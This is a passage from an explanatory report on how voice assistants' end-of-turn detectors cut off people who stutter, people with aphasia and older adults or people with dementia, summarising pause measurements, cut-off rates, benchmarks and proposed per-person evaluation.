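The average cut-off rate is only 0.2 percentage points higher than it would be if the system worked equally well for everyone. But if cut-offs are independent, a typical user has a 26 percent chance of at least one cut-off over ten requests, compared with 93 percent for a user in the small group.

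The average can improve while the small group is cut off more often. If an update lowers the majority's cut-off rate from 3 to 2.5 percent and raises the small group's from 23.8 to 50 percent, the average falls from 3.2 to 3.0 percent. The median and 95th-percentile rates would also improve, because the small group makes up only the 1 percent of users with the highest rates.

A small benchmark may not include anyone from such a group. Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 has 12 speakers and TurnBench has 106. If 1 percent of the population belongs to the group, a random sample of 12 people has an 89 percent chance of missing it, and a random sample of 106 has a 34 percent chance. Neither benchmark's sample was random, and voice actors are probably less likely than the general population to have trouble speaking.

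| Benchmark | Whose speech it uses | Groups it compares |
|---|---|---|
| TurnBench | English-speaking voice actors | None |
| Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 | 12 people, some from Korean or Russian backgrounds | None |
| τ-Voice | Synthetic callers | Accents, by tasks completed |
| TACT | Mostly real speakers from public recordings | Age, gender, first-language region and speaking rate |

None of the four gives separate results for people who stutter or have aphasia or dementia. Only TACT gives any result by age. Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 includes second-language speakers but doesn't give a separate interruption rate for them.

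Negi and colleagues propose a minimum standard for reports on voice agents. Each report would define exactly where each delay starts and ends, give the slowest response times as well as the typical one, and show whether the timing suited the context. It would also list the language, accents and noise conditions of the test, and cover recovery from interruptions and whether the system really completed its task. All ten of the published reports they picked at random fell short of the full standard. The standard would make delays much easier to compare, but it doesn't require results for each person.

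A per-person report would start with how the participant speaks, including how many pauses they make per turn and how long the pauses last. It would then give the share of pauses and the share of turns at which the system cut in, the ends of turns it missed, and the typical and longest delays. It should also record whether the person finished the request after a cut-off, since repeating one word is very different from giving up. A developer could then show the full range of results across participants, including the worst. If participants agreed to describe their speech, age and first language, the developer could also compare groups.

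Each person would need to record enough utterances for their cut-off rate to be measured reliably. The 12 speakers in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 contributed about eight recordings each. Someone whose true cut-off rate was 23.8 percent would have an 11 percent chance of not being cut off in any of eight recordings. With 100 utterances, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish a rate of 23.8 percent from one of 3 percent.

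## How often are people who stutter cut off?

The clearest measurement comes from Apple researchers Lea, Huang and colleagues, in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023). They took an end-of-turn detector tuned to cut off 3 percent of the general population's utterances and ran it on recordings of 41 people with moderate or severe stuttering. It cut off 23.8 percent of their utterances. For seven of the 41, it cut off more than half.

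About 1 percent of people stutter. In a moment of stuttering, the speaker usually knows the word and can't produce it.

### What a detector receives

Researchers usually sort moments of stuttering into repetitions, prolongations and blocks, although a single moment often combines them.

Blocks are the hardest type of stutter for a detector to handle. Alm, Brösemyr and colleagues (2025), in *Stuttering*, describe two ways blocks produce silence. The airway may close completely at the larynx, tongue or lips, or the vocal folds may stay too far apart to vibrate, so that air flows out without voice. The muscles may be tense and even tremble, typically seven to nine times a second, without making a sound. Someone sitting opposite might see the speaker's eyes close or jaw move and know that a word is coming, but a microphone picks up only silence or a faint breath.

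How much a block resembles the end of a turn depends on where it falls. Suppose a user wants to ask "What's the weather in Boston?" and blocks on "Boston". For a detector that uses the words, the incomplete phrase "What's the weather in" is good evidence that the user hasn't finished. If the user blocks on "in" instead, the words so far, "What's the weather", form a complete question and silence follows, just as at the real end of a turn.

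Prolongations and repetitions are easier for a detector to handle. A prolonged "mmm" is continuous sound, so voice activity detection normally labels it as speech and the silence timer never starts. A repetition is a series of short sounds separated by short silences. Alm and colleagues recorded a man who made about five failed attempts at a Swedish word, roughly 0.6 seconds apart, before saying it fluently. A 0.5-second timer would probably restart at each attempt, but a detector that ignores sounds shorter than 0.2 seconds, as Pipecat's does by default, might miss some of the attempts.

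Repetitions can also cause transcription errors. *Analysis and Tuning of a Voice Assistant System for Dysfluent Speech* (Mitra, Huang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier Apple study of 18 people who stutter, gives the example of a recogniser that transcribed one stuttered word as "add add add address". One speaker in the study repeated the first sounds of commands for up to 15 seconds. A detector that depends on the transcript then has to predict the end of the turn from text containing words the speaker never intended.

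An experiment on podcast recordings suggests that voice activity detection discards blocks in particular. In *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection*, Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise different kinds of stuttering in three-second clips, then deleted everything that a standard voice activity detector, on a strict setting, labelled as non-speech. The model's F1 score fell by 12 percentage points for blocks, 5.1 for sound repetitions, 1.5 for prolongations and 0.7 for fillers. The evidence is indirect, and the loss for blocks shrank to 3.6 points when the researchers adjusted the model's decision threshold to the processed audio.

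### More pauses, and some very long ones

In *Automatic temporal analysis of speech* (Yawatkar, Chow and Usler, 2025), 17 adults who stutter and 18 who do not stutter read the same 236-word passage aloud. The adults who stutter made an average of 55 pauses longer than 150 ms, compared with 31 for the others. These pauses were about the same length in both groups (484 and 451 ms).

The people who stutter also varied widely. One stuttered on fewer than 3 percent of syllables but made about 100 of the longer pauses. Reading aloud removes the need to plan sentences, so the counts may not apply to conversation.

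An average of about half a second also hides the long pauses that are most likely to cause cut-offs. *Dysphonia in adults with developmental stuttering* gives estimated block lengths for 20 adults: under one second for seven, about a second for five, and between 2 and 9 seconds for eight. Fifteen of the 20 had a very mild stutter on a standard clinical scale, so at least three of the eight with the longest blocks were in that group. A mild rating therefore doesn't rule out blocks longer than an ordinary timer allows. However, the study observed blocks in only 11 participants, so some estimates may refer to other moments of stuttering.

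### Apple's recordings

Lea and colleagues asked 91 people who stutter to record 121 voice-assistant commands each, and most also dictated ten short messages. The prompts described tasks, such as finding out when a place opens, and participants chose their own wording. They recorded themselves alone, on a smartphone, in a quiet place. A speech-language pathologist rated each person's stuttering as mild (up to 5 percent of words), moderate (6 to 20 percent) or severe (more than 20 percent).

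The first 50 participants, half of them with mild stuttering, supplied data for tuning the detector. The other 41, who formed the test group, all had moderate or severe stuttering, so their average cut-off rate of 23.8 percent doesn't describe everyone who stutters. The group's median rate was lower, at 16.8 percent, because some people with very high rates pulled the average up.

The detector was a model that used the length of the user's silence and the likelihood that the latest word was the last. Apple had trained it on complete utterances from the general population. Access to the words evidently wasn't enough to keep it from cutting off people who stutter.

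To find out which kinds of disfluency were associated with cut-offs, Lea and colleagues ranked the 41 people by cut-off rate and by how often they produced each kind, then correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Disfluency | Utterances containing it | Correlation with cut-off rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 38.7% | 0.64 |
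| Fillers | 2.8% | 0.48 |
| Part-word repetitions | 58.6% | 0.44 |
| Whole-word repetitions | 5.5% | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Prolongations | 36.4% | 0.17 (not significant) |

Blocks had the strongest link to cut-offs. The correlation for fillers is surprising, since an "um" should make the detector wait. But these figures compare people, not individual silences, so people who say "um" a lot may have high cut-off rates because they also block a lot. Even if every cut-off happened at a block, the detector must have waited through the blocks in more than a third of the utterances that contained one.

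People who often repeated parts of words had many more recognition errors (a correlation of 0.85), while frequent blocks had no significant link to those errors. An assistant might therefore transcribe the words of someone who blocks correctly, but cut them off and answer only half of the request.

### The price of a longer wait

Lea and colleagues then raised the threshold at which the detector ended the turn. They used the first group's recordings to choose one threshold each for mild, moderate and severe stuttering, set so that it would cut off 3 percent of utterances from people at that severity. They then tested all three thresholds on the second group. The delay is the time from the end of the utterance until the system stops listening.

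| Threshold tuned for | Utterances cut off | Median delay | Delay exceeded in 5% of utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
| Mild stuttering | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
| Moderate stuttering | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| Severe stuttering | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

The mild setting prevents about 19 cut-offs per 100 utterances and adds 1.22 seconds to each reply. If the median delay is close to the average, that is 6.5 seconds of extra waiting for each cut-off prevented. Going from the mild setting to the moderate one adds about 22 seconds of waiting for each additional cut-off prevented, and going from moderate to severe adds about 54.

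The first step looks worthwhile for this group. The commands in Mitra and colleagues' recordings lasted about 6 seconds on average, so a user who is cut off loses roughly that much time repeating the command. They also have to sit through the mistaken answer and call up the assistant again. The later steps make sense for someone who finds a cut-off much worse than the time it wastes, or who is cut off far more often than average. Someone who was rarely cut off at the old setting would mostly get slower answers. Lea and colleagues suggest letting users choose between a few settings.

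### What the recordings leave out

The comparison with 3 percent is only approximate. That figure was a target for Apple's data from the general population, and Lea and colleagues had no fluent speakers record the same commands under the same conditions. The gap is probably too large to result only from the lack of a matched comparison, but saying that people who stutter get cut off eight times as often would be too precise.

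The utterances were also short, with a median of six words. A longer request gives the speaker more chances to block, so the share of turns cut off could be higher in open conversation.

People may have stuttered less in Apple's recordings because they recorded alone. According to Alm and colleagues, people often stutter much less when they talk alone without intending to communicate. *Unraveling the mystery of stuttering* describes how stuttering changes with the situation and from day to day. In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter, and most said they stuttered considerably more in formal or high-pressure situations. Apple's recordings may be fairly close to how people talk to an assistant alone at home, but they could underestimate how often people are cut off when they call a bank's automated phone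 line.

The study also provides little evidence about older people who stutter. Of the 91 speakers, 53 also took part in Apple's survey, where only three of the 61 respondents were 60 or older.

Lea and colleagues tested the detector on finished recordings, so it never interrupted anyone. Their results therefore can't show how being cut off affects a speaker's next attempt.

### What people who stutter report

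In mid-2022, Apple surveyed 61 people in the United States about their experience with real products. Two said that voice assistants always cut them off and 23 said that it happened often, a total of 41 percent. Cut-offs were also the most common reason for not using assistants more, given by 36 of the 59 people who had used one (61 percent), while 34 said that assistants didn't understand their speech well enough. Of the 57 who had experienced cut-offs, 44 thought that the system had treated a pause or block as the end of their speech.

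Twenty-seven respondents had used devices with a button to hold down while talking, which lets the user decide when the turn ends. All of them found it useful, and 14 found it extremely useful. It prevented cut-offs, and some people said it also made them feel less rushed or less worried about blocking. But the user has to be able to reach and hold the button, which doesn't work for a smart speaker across the room.

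For *Exploring Smart Speaker User Experience for People Who Stammer* (2022), Bleakley, Rough and colleagues gave 11 people in the UK who stammer (another word for stutter) a Google Nest device and asked them to keep a diary for three weeks. The researchers didn't record the conversations or assess how severely the participants stammered, so the study gives no cut-off rate. But it does show how people experience cut-offs and what they do to avoid them.

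Many participants wanted the device to wait longer, although a few said it already waited longer than other devices they had used. One participant explained that during a block "either no sound or a repetitive sound comes out", so the device might wrongly detect the end of their turn. Another tended to prolong the first sound of "OK Google", and the device stopped listening while they were still saying it. Prolongations can evidently cause cut-offs too, although Apple's data showed no significant link between the two.

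Participants repeated commands, replaced difficult words, took deep breaths and spoke in a slow, controlled way. One stuck to a command they knew they could say without stammering. These strategies sometimes worked, but they take effort that a cut-off rate doesn't measure.

*Cripping AI* (2026), which draws on the nonprofit AImpower.org's work with people who stutter, points out that a speaker can sound fluent by replacing every word they block on. An assistant might rarely cut that person off, but only because they avoid the words they wanted to use.

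Participants also compared the device with human listeners. One of them said, "People don't stop listening when I can't get a word out." Some people who stammer find it easier to talk once they have told the listener that they stammer, but they had no way to tell the device.

### The loop between time pressure and stuttering

One respondent to Apple's survey said their smart speaker treated the slightest pause as the end of their turn. "It creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse," they wrote. If rushing causes more or longer blocks, each cut-off makes another more likely.

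Participants in Bleakley and colleagues' study described a similar loop. When a command failed, they felt more pressure on the next attempt, and expecting trouble could make them block on words they could normally say.

This has a plausible physical explanation. Alm and colleagues explain that people typically respond to a blocked airway by pushing, which increases muscle tension and can cause tremor. Someone who feels that time is running out may push harder and stay stuck longer.

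Other research offers some support. In *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer*, people said the pressure of giving evidence made them more anxious about stammering, which made them stammer more. *The role of anticipation and neuroticism in developmental stuttering* found that people who expected to stutter more were also more disfluent when reading aloud, though they may have just predicted their own speech correctly. None of these studies interrupted people and measured whether they then stuttered more, so the loop is credible, but we can't tell from this evidence how strong it is.

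Even a modest effect could matter. Suppose someone is cut off in half of their first attempts at a command. If the risk were the same on the second attempt, they would be cut off twice in a row on 25 percent of commands. If the first cut-off raised the risk to 60 percent (an invented figure), this would happen on 30 percent.

The loop could also help the user. People who expect the system to wait may feel less rushed and block less, as some users of the hold-down button suggested. If so, a longer wait would prevent more cut-offs in real use than Apple's test on recordings could show.

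### Stuttering as a sign that more is coming

Stuttering can also help a detector. A silence after a repeated part of a word, as in "Call my b-b-", is almost certainly a pause, because people don't finish a turn partway through a word. Earlier blocks in the same turn also help, because they suggest that this speaker's pauses can be long.

The formula for trained detectors shows how much these clues could change the estimate. In the earlier flight example, one second of silence raised the chance that speaker A had finished from 60 percent to over 90 percent. If half of a speaker's pauses last longer than a second, the same silence would raise it only to 75 percent. If that speaker's silence followed a repeated part of a word and the initial estimate was 2 percent, it would rise only to 4 percent.

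Blocks, the kind of stuttering most closely linked to cut-offs, are also the hardest to recognise. Pattanayak and colleagues measured how often their model gave a higher score to a clip with a certain kind of stuttering than to a clip without it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the original audio, the model was right 87% of the time for fillers, 84% for sound repetitions and 72% for blocks.

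The score for blocks fell to 0.62 after simulated noise reduction, loudness adjustment, compression and removal of non-speech. Retraining the model on the processed audio raised it only to 0.63. Systems that remove silence early may therefore lose information they need to recognise a block.

A detector also can't rule out a block just because someone has spoken fluently so far. Mitra and colleagues note that the same person may stutter many times in one utterance and not at all in another.

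### What is known about current products

Apple's figures come from a 2022 turn-based system, so they can't be applied directly to ChatGPT, Gemini or the current Siri. But current turn-based systems still cut off anyone whose silent block outlasts the time limit, which is 500 to 800 ms for a timer and 2.5 to 3 seconds for LiveKit and Smart Turn.

Less is known about how well current detectors and full-duplex models recognise shorter blocks. Researchers still rely on Apple's study. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech AI, cites it as evidence that voice activity detection disadvantages people who stutter. Toyin and colleagues reviewed 228 papers on stuttered speech and found that 170 dealt with identifying stuttering. Their classification of research areas doesn't include when a system should stop listening.

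Being cut off was a common complaint among the people Toyin and colleagues surveyed. The researchers call the problem "Impatient ASR" (automatic speech recognition) because respondents often described assistants that stopped listening during blocks, repetitions or long pauses. About 42 percent of the 40 respondents didn't use voice-based AI tools at all. The survey shows that people still have this problem, but it doesn't give separate results for older assistants and newer conversational models.

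Tests on hesitant speech, such as Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, don't show how often people who stutter are cut off, because they give no separate results for them. *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (2026) reports that a full-duplex system called Gander started speaking too early in 8.0 percent of turns, compared with 13.5 percent for GPT-Realtime. The comparison figures in that test match those in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3. Gander may be better at waiting through ordinary hesitations, but this result doesn't show how it would handle a three-second block.

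*DuplexSLA* (2026) found that open full-duplex models performed very badly on pauses unless developers had trained them specifically on them. Handling silent blocks probably also requires targeted training, with recordings of people who stutter.

Such recordings also need reliable labels. In Apple's study, annotators guessed what each speaker had intended to say, and the speakers didn't check the result. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026), by a team that includes a researcher who stutters, describes labelling guidelines that people who stutter helped design. The team then reviewed annotated recordings with four of the speakers and discussed how the labels would work for uses such as captions and smart-speaker commands. Developers could likewise ask speakers which silences were blocks and where they had finished speaking.

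## What happens when a speaker with aphasia pauses?

A person with aphasia often knows what they mean but, unlike someone who is stuttering, can't find the word. Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain damage, usually a stroke. It can affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing, but leaves intelligence largely intact. According to *R-SPEAK, an AI-Based Smartphone App to Enhance Communication*, about 41 percent of stroke survivors in the UK have it. Some people with aphasia occasionally struggle to find a word, while others can't say any words.

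*Pausing Patterns Across Speech Tasks in Individuals Diagnosed With Broca's Aphasia* (Low, 2025) describes two broad forms of aphasia. People with fluent aphasia speak in full sentences, but these often contain invented words or carry little meaning. People with non-fluent aphasia speak slowly and with effort, mostly in short phrases. In Broca's aphasia, a non-fluent type, speakers tend to leave out small grammatical words such as "the" and "to".

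Aphasia affects which words a speaker produces and how long it takes to produce them. Dysarthria distorts speech because the muscles are weak, paralysed or poorly coordinated, which mainly makes words harder for a voice assistant to recognise. *NUVA* (2021), which describes software for checking spoken words in aphasia therapy, gives the example of someone with dysarthria who finds the word "spoon" but pronounces it "poon". A stroke can cause both conditions.

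### How long the pauses are

Low used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of speech, to compare the pauses of 16 people with moderate Broca's aphasia and 16 people with no neurological disorder, matched for gender and approximate age. Everyone with aphasia also had apraxia of speech, which is difficulty planning the movements needed to speak. Each person answered interview questions, told a personal story, described a picture and retold Cinderella. Pauses within utterances averaged 1.41 seconds for the speakers with aphasia and 0.74 seconds for the others, and the difference was largest among the longest pauses.

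| Length of pause | Share of pauses, Broca's aphasia | Share of pauses, no aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Over 0.5 s | 71% | 53% |
| Over 1 s | 38.5% | 17.1% |
| Over 2 s | 16.5% | 3.9% |
| Over 3 s | 7.8% | 1.6% |

These are not cut-off rates, partly because Low counted a silence, an "um" and another silence as one long pause. A voice activity detector would normally label the "um" as speech and restart the timer. Pauses without any filler were shorter, averaging 0.75 to 1.13 seconds for the speakers with aphasia, depending on the task, and 0.52 to 0.59 seconds for the others. Many would still outlast a typical silence timer of 500 to 800 ms.

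Low found no significant difference in how often speakers with and without aphasia paused. The averages for each kind of pause add up to roughly 2.2 pauses per utterance with aphasia and 1.4 without. Low suggests that counting every hesitation of at least 250 ms may have hidden a real difference, because fluent speakers make many short pauses too.

*Investigating silent pauses in connected speech* (Angelopoulou, Kasselimis and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 Greek speakers who had aphasia after a stroke with 64 healthy speakers. When describing a picture, the speakers with aphasia paused more often (about 26 silent pauses per 100 words, compared with 13 for the healthy speakers) and for longer (1.29 seconds on average, compared with 0.93). When telling a personal story, they still paused more often (21 times per 100 words, compared with 16), but their pauses were not significantly longer.

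Describing a picture requires particular words, while someone telling their own story can choose words they are able to find. Many requests to a voice assistant are more like describing a picture, because the speaker needs the specific name of the person to call or the song to play.

Average pause length also varied widely among speakers with aphasia. In the picture task, one averaged 0.45 seconds and another 3.64 seconds. Angelopoulou and colleagues excluded anyone who spoke fewer than 30 words per minute, so their figures leave out some of the people a timer would probably cut off most. The healthy speakers were also about 16 years younger on average than those with aphasia, although the researchers cite their own unpublished data in which age made no significant difference.

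People with mild or fluent aphasia can pause a lot too. In *Temporal and Episodic Analyses of the Story of Cinderella in Latent Aphasia*, DeDe and Salis (2019) compared three groups of ten AphasiaBank speakers. One group had anomic aphasia, a fluent type in which the main difficulty is finding words. Another had latent aphasia, meaning they had subtle difficulties after a stroke but scored in the normal range on a standard aphasia test. The third group had no aphasia.

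In the average story told by someone with anomic aphasia, silence took up 95 of 223 seconds (43 percent). It took up 52 of 139 seconds (37 percent) for speakers with latent aphasia and 10 of 169 seconds (6 percent) for speakers without aphasia. The 6 percent figure seems low, since *AphaVoice* (2026), which describes a synthetic voice that imitates aphasia, cites a study in which silence made up 21 percent of healthy people's speech. Even compared with 21 percent, both groups with aphasia were silent for far more of the time. People with latent aphasia can pass an aphasia test and evidently still pause much more than a detector's designers expect.

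Longer sentences make the problem worse. Salis and DeDe (2022), in *Sentence Production in a Discourse Context in Latent Aphasia*, analysed the same 30 speakers and reported pause times that appear to be totals for each sentence. In short sentences, people with anomic aphasia paused for an average of 2.5 seconds and people without aphasia for 0.5 seconds. In long sentences, the averages were 6.6 and 1.3 seconds. Salis and DeDe suggest that people with latent aphasia may benefit from using shorter sentences. Shorter sentences would probably also reduce cut-offs by voice assistants, but users would have to change how they speak.

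### When a word search outlasts the limit

Suppose a user with aphasia says "Remind me to call the", searches for four seconds and then says "plumber". A 600 ms timer would end the turn long before the last word. A trained detector should do better, because hardly anyone finishes a turn on "the". *Grammar in 'agrammatical' aphasia* notes that a pause in this position probably means the speaker is looking for a noun. But Smart Turn and LiveKit would cut the user off at their 2.5- to 3-second limits even if the detector classified the pause correctly.

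The assistant might then ask whom to call, just as the user finds the word. It might also save a reminder that says only "call the".

Starting again may be harder for this user than for most people. DeDe and Salis think people with latent aphasia process language more slowly, so part of a planned sentence may fade before the rest is ready. If so, an interruption could make the user lose words they had already found. No one appears to have tested this with a voice assistant.

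### When the words mislead the detector

Detectors that rely on the speaker's words can also make mistakes well before the time limit, because they were trained on finished and unfinished sentences from people who rarely leave out grammatical words.

Two users want to hear the Beatles but can't immediately think of the name. One says "Play songs by the" and stops. The words "by the" show that a name is still to come. The other, who has Broca's aphasia, leaves those words out and says "Play songs". Without them, the request is a complete command, so a detector could reasonably give it a high chance of being the whole turn, and the assistant would start playing something else.

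The opposite error happens when a finished turn looks unfinished. A user who wants to phone their daughter might say only "My daughter". This looks to a language model like the start of a sentence such as "My daughter is coming on Friday", so the system keeps waiting. The user may think the system didn't hear them and try again just as the time limit runs out and the assistant starts to reply.

A longer time limit would help the user who was searching for "plumber", but it would make the user who said "My daughter" wait even longer. The assistant's previous question can settle some of these cases, for example if it was "Who would you like to call?"

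Detectors that use sound might avoid some of these errors, but Low notes that Broca's aphasia often affects intonation and rhythm too. Fillers are also an unreliable clue, because 58 percent of the pauses by speakers with aphasia in Low's recordings contained none.

### How human partners handle a word search

Human listeners face the same uncertainty, but they can see the speaker and help them find the word. The conversation researcher Charles Goodwin spent years filming a man called Chil at home with his family. Goodwin, Goodwin and Olsher (2002), in *Producing Sense with Nonsense Syllables*, explain that a massive stroke had left Chil with a vocabulary of three words ("yes", "no" and "and") and only his left arm for gesturing. He still took an active part in conversation. Goodwin (1995), in *Co-Constructing Meaning in Conversations With an Aphasic Man*, shows how the people around him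 suggested meanings, which Chil accepted or rejected.

Goodwin's *Introduction* (2003) to a book on conversation and brain damage treats searching for a word as something speakers and listeners do together. It builds on earlier work by Charles and Marjorie Goodwin on people without aphasia. Someone searching for a word typically looks away with a thoughtful expression, which shows others that the turn isn't over. Looking back at a listener can invite that person to help.

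After a pause, the speaker often gives a hint, the partner guesses, and the speaker confirms or rejects the guess. Laakso and Klippi (1999) examine this pattern in *A closer look at the “hint and guess” sequences in aphasic conversation*. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025), a study of communication aids for people with aphasia, gives the example of a man who couldn't find the word "sugar" and said "coffee", and his mother understood. If an assistant had asked him what to add to his shopping list, it would probably have treated "coffee" as the answer.

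Help can also be unwelcome. One participant in the same study complained that people turn to her husband for answers when "They just need to wait for me to finish." Another said that people sometimes walk away, but she found it helpful when her husband asked questions such as "Do you mean chicken?", so the same person may want help from one partner and more time from another. *Communicating with someone with aphasia*, advice from the speech therapy company Expressable, recommends waiting and helping only when the person asks.

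A third participant found it "very embarrassing" to keep people waiting, and participants often simplified what they wanted to say. If a system rarely cuts these users off, that could be partly because they have given up trying to say some things, just as some people who stutter avoid difficult words.

Conversation partners can learn to handle this better. Aura Kagan, a Canadian speech-language pathologist, developed a method called supported conversation, which teaches partners to make clear that they know the person is competent and to give them time. Partners also learn to offer other ways to respond, such as yes/no questions, written keywords and pictures, and then to check that they have understood. In a controlled trial that Kagan and colleagues published in 2001, 20 volunteers learned the method and 20 did not. The trained volunteers were better at bringing out what people with aphasia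 knew and thought. The people with aphasia they spoke to also communicated better, although they had received no training.

An assistant without a camera can't see the look that shows whether a user is still searching for a word or wants help. If the user says "Turn on the, the" and stops, the assistant would need another signal, such as a phrase or a button, to know whether to wait or offer a word. Whether it should offer words at all depends on what the user wants.

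### What is known about voice assistants

No study appears to report how often a voice assistant or language-model agent cuts off people with aphasia. Clinical researchers have measured the pauses, but the cut-offs in the examples above are inferred from those measurements and from how detectors work.

The inference is strong for simple timers but weaker for trained detectors and full-duplex models, which may sometimes recognise that a speaker is searching for a word. The size of the problem is also uncertain because the pauses were measured in stories, interviews and picture descriptions. A short, familiar command such as "lights on" might contain no pause, while someone with severe aphasia might pause far longer than the speakers in these studies.

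Some users evidently get cut off. The National Aphasia Association, a US charity, gives no figures but describes the frustration of using Alexa or Siri when "She starts responding before you've completed your thought".

The closest study of actual use is *Use and acceptance of voice assistants among people with aphasia in Germany* (2023), a survey with eight respondents. Only two of them used voice assistants, but both did so several times a day, for things like timers, calls and messages. One valued getting answers without seeming stupid, but said the assistant talked too fast and sometimes couldn't understand her commands. The survey doesn't show whether any of those failures happened because the assistant cut her off. Most respondents had to complete a long online questionnaire, which probably kept out many people with more severe aphasia.

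The survey article also describes an experimental Alexa application that helps people find words for food and kitchen items. It asks questions and then suggests a word, much as a human partner does in a hint-and-guess sequence. Two people with aphasia tried it, and the researchers concluded that users would accept at most five or six questions. Each question adds another turn in which the system could cut the user off.

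Cut-offs could mislead therapists too. In *Speech and Language Practitioners’ Experiences of Commercially Available Voice-Assisted Technology*, two therapists reported using Alexa and Siri to show people with apraxia how intelligible their speech was. According to Low, 81 percent of people with Broca's aphasia also have apraxia. If the assistant stops listening during a pause, a client who pronounced every word clearly could think their speech was the problem.

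Synthetic speech could help developers find obvious failures. The two AphaVoice voices speak at 77 and 82 words per minute and are silent about half the time, close to the figures *AphaVoice* cites for real speakers with aphasia. But matching the total silence doesn't ensure that the pauses fall where a real person would search for a word.

AphasiaBank would be a better place to start. Researchers could run current detectors on its recordings and count how often each one ends a turn too early. They would first have to mark where each speaker had finished, since the transcripts divide speech into utterances, and one turn can contain several. They would also need to check the results in live use, because a person telling the Cinderella story to a patient interviewer may pause differently when talking to a machine that interrupts.

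## Are older adults and people with dementia interrupted more?

People with dementia are probably interrupted more, because their pauses tend to be much longer than those of other people their age. Healthy older adults may also be interrupted somewhat more often than younger ones, but the evidence is mixed and people of the same age differ a lot. Most of the evidence comes from recordings of how people speak. One study did count how often a companion robot interrupted older adults, but it had no younger group for comparison.

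### Healthy ageing

Older adults speak 20 to 25 percent more slowly than young adults, according to research cited in the companion-robot study, *Between reality and delusion* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues, 2025). People of similar age can differ by as much. *Perceptual and Acoustical Features of Dysarthria in Essential Tremor* cites an average of 3.6 syllables per second for healthy adults aged 65 to 75, with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two thirds of them would therefore speak at 3.1 to 4.1 syllables per second, and someone at the bottom of that range speaks about 24 percent more slowly than someone at the top.

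Slow speech alone doesn't set off a silence timer, but slower speakers may also pause for longer. Suppose speaker A from the earlier example slows down by 20 to 25 percent and all of A's pauses stretch in proportion. The median pause would grow from 0.5 seconds to about 0.65, and a one-second timer would cut in at 22 to 25 percent of pauses, roughly double the original 12 percent.

It is unclear whether healthy people's pauses lengthen this much with age. Neither the unpublished Greek data mentioned earlier nor the small age gap in TACT scores shows that they do. Names get harder to recall as people get older, but it is unclear how much silence this adds.

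*A Methodological Approach to Quantifying Silent Pauses, Speech Rate, and Articulation Rate* found that healthy speakers made longer pauses when telling a personal story than when describing a picture. An older person telling a companion robot about their life may pause for longer simply because they are telling a story.

Long pauses are therefore weak evidence of illness. *Age distribution of speech duration measures in healthy individuals* (Kwak, Liberman and Cho, 2025) argues that researchers need a baseline from healthy people of many ages, because departures from it could indicate disease. Long pauses are a good reason for an assistant to wait longer, but they don't establish that the user is old or has dementia.

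### Longer pauses in dementia

Dementia is a decline in memory, thinking or language severe enough to interfere with daily life. Alzheimer's disease is its most common cause. People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) have a measurable decline but can still mostly manage on their own.

In *Speech patterns in responses to questions asked by an intelligent virtual agent*, Walker, Pevy and colleagues (2023) had a talking head on a laptop ask people about their weekend and the recent news. Participants pressed a key when they finished an answer, so the system did not have to detect the end of their turn. The table gives group medians, except for age, which is an average. The pause figures count only silences of at least half a second.

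| | Healthy | MCI | Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26 | 31 | 7 |
| Average age, where known | 67 | 64 | 64 |
| Average length of a person's pauses | 0.99 s | 1.24 s | 2.66 s |
| Share of the answer spent silent | 30% | 41% | 67% |
| Syllables per second, including pauses | 2.87 | 2.47 | 1.79 |

The healthy group was slightly older than the other two, so age can't explain why its pauses were shorter. For the typical participant with Alzheimer's, the average pause was longer than LiveKit's 2.5-second limit. But this group had only seven people, and the questions were about recent memories, which Alzheimer's affects early. Someone asking a voice assistant to turn on the light would probably pause less.

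A 500 ms timer, a setting some current systems use, would have interrupted even the healthy participants at practically every pause the study counted.

The groups also overlap. Three of the 31 people with MCI made no pause of half a second or more. In *Linguistic changes in neurodegenerative diseases relate to clinical symptoms*, patients' pauses were 27 percent longer on average than those of healthy older adults, but pause lengths varied widely within each group. Assuming both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient would therefore have longer pauses than a randomly chosen healthy person only about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups were identical.

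Addlesee's doctoral thesis, *Incremental multi-party conversational AI for people with dementia*, found that people with dementia also paused significantly more often and for significantly longer than people without it when talking to a voice system. A partner took part in 28 percent of their interactions. If the partner speaks during a pause, a system designed for one user may treat the partner's words as part of the user's request.

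### Recovering from an interruption

Addlesee and Eshghi (2024) say in *You have interrupted me again!* that voice assistants often end the user's turn and start talking when the user pauses briefly mid-sentence, and they argue that this is a particular problem for people with dementia. As evidence, they cite earlier research and show one real exchange in which an assistant interrupted a user who had paused. They don't report how often users are cut off, because their experiments are about what an assistant should do after it has interrupted.

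For these experiments, Addlesee and Eshghi created 21,000 unfinished questions, mostly by removing a name from the end, because people tend to pause just before names. For example, "Who was the father of Queen Elizabeth II?" became "Who was the father of". One method for handling these questions had a language model guess the missing words. Another identified what was missing, took the rest of the question from a second turn, and combined the two parts.

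The second method answered only 0.77 percent fewer questions correctly than a system that received the whole question. Guessing the rest of the question worked much worse, since a question that starts with "Who wrote" could end with any book.

An assistant has to ask for the missing words. Addlesee and Eshghi paid people to write 3,000 suitable follow-up questions and found that only the larger language models they tested could do the same, and only after seeing examples. Addlesee later built the method into a robot for memory clinic patients. If someone stops after "Who was the author of", such a system can ask "Author of what?" so the user doesn't have to repeat the whole question.

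This makes a cut-off less disruptive but doesn't prevent it. In the experiments, the missing words were always available for the second turn, but a person who paused because they couldn't remember a name may still not remember it when the assistant asks.

### Reading commands to Alexa

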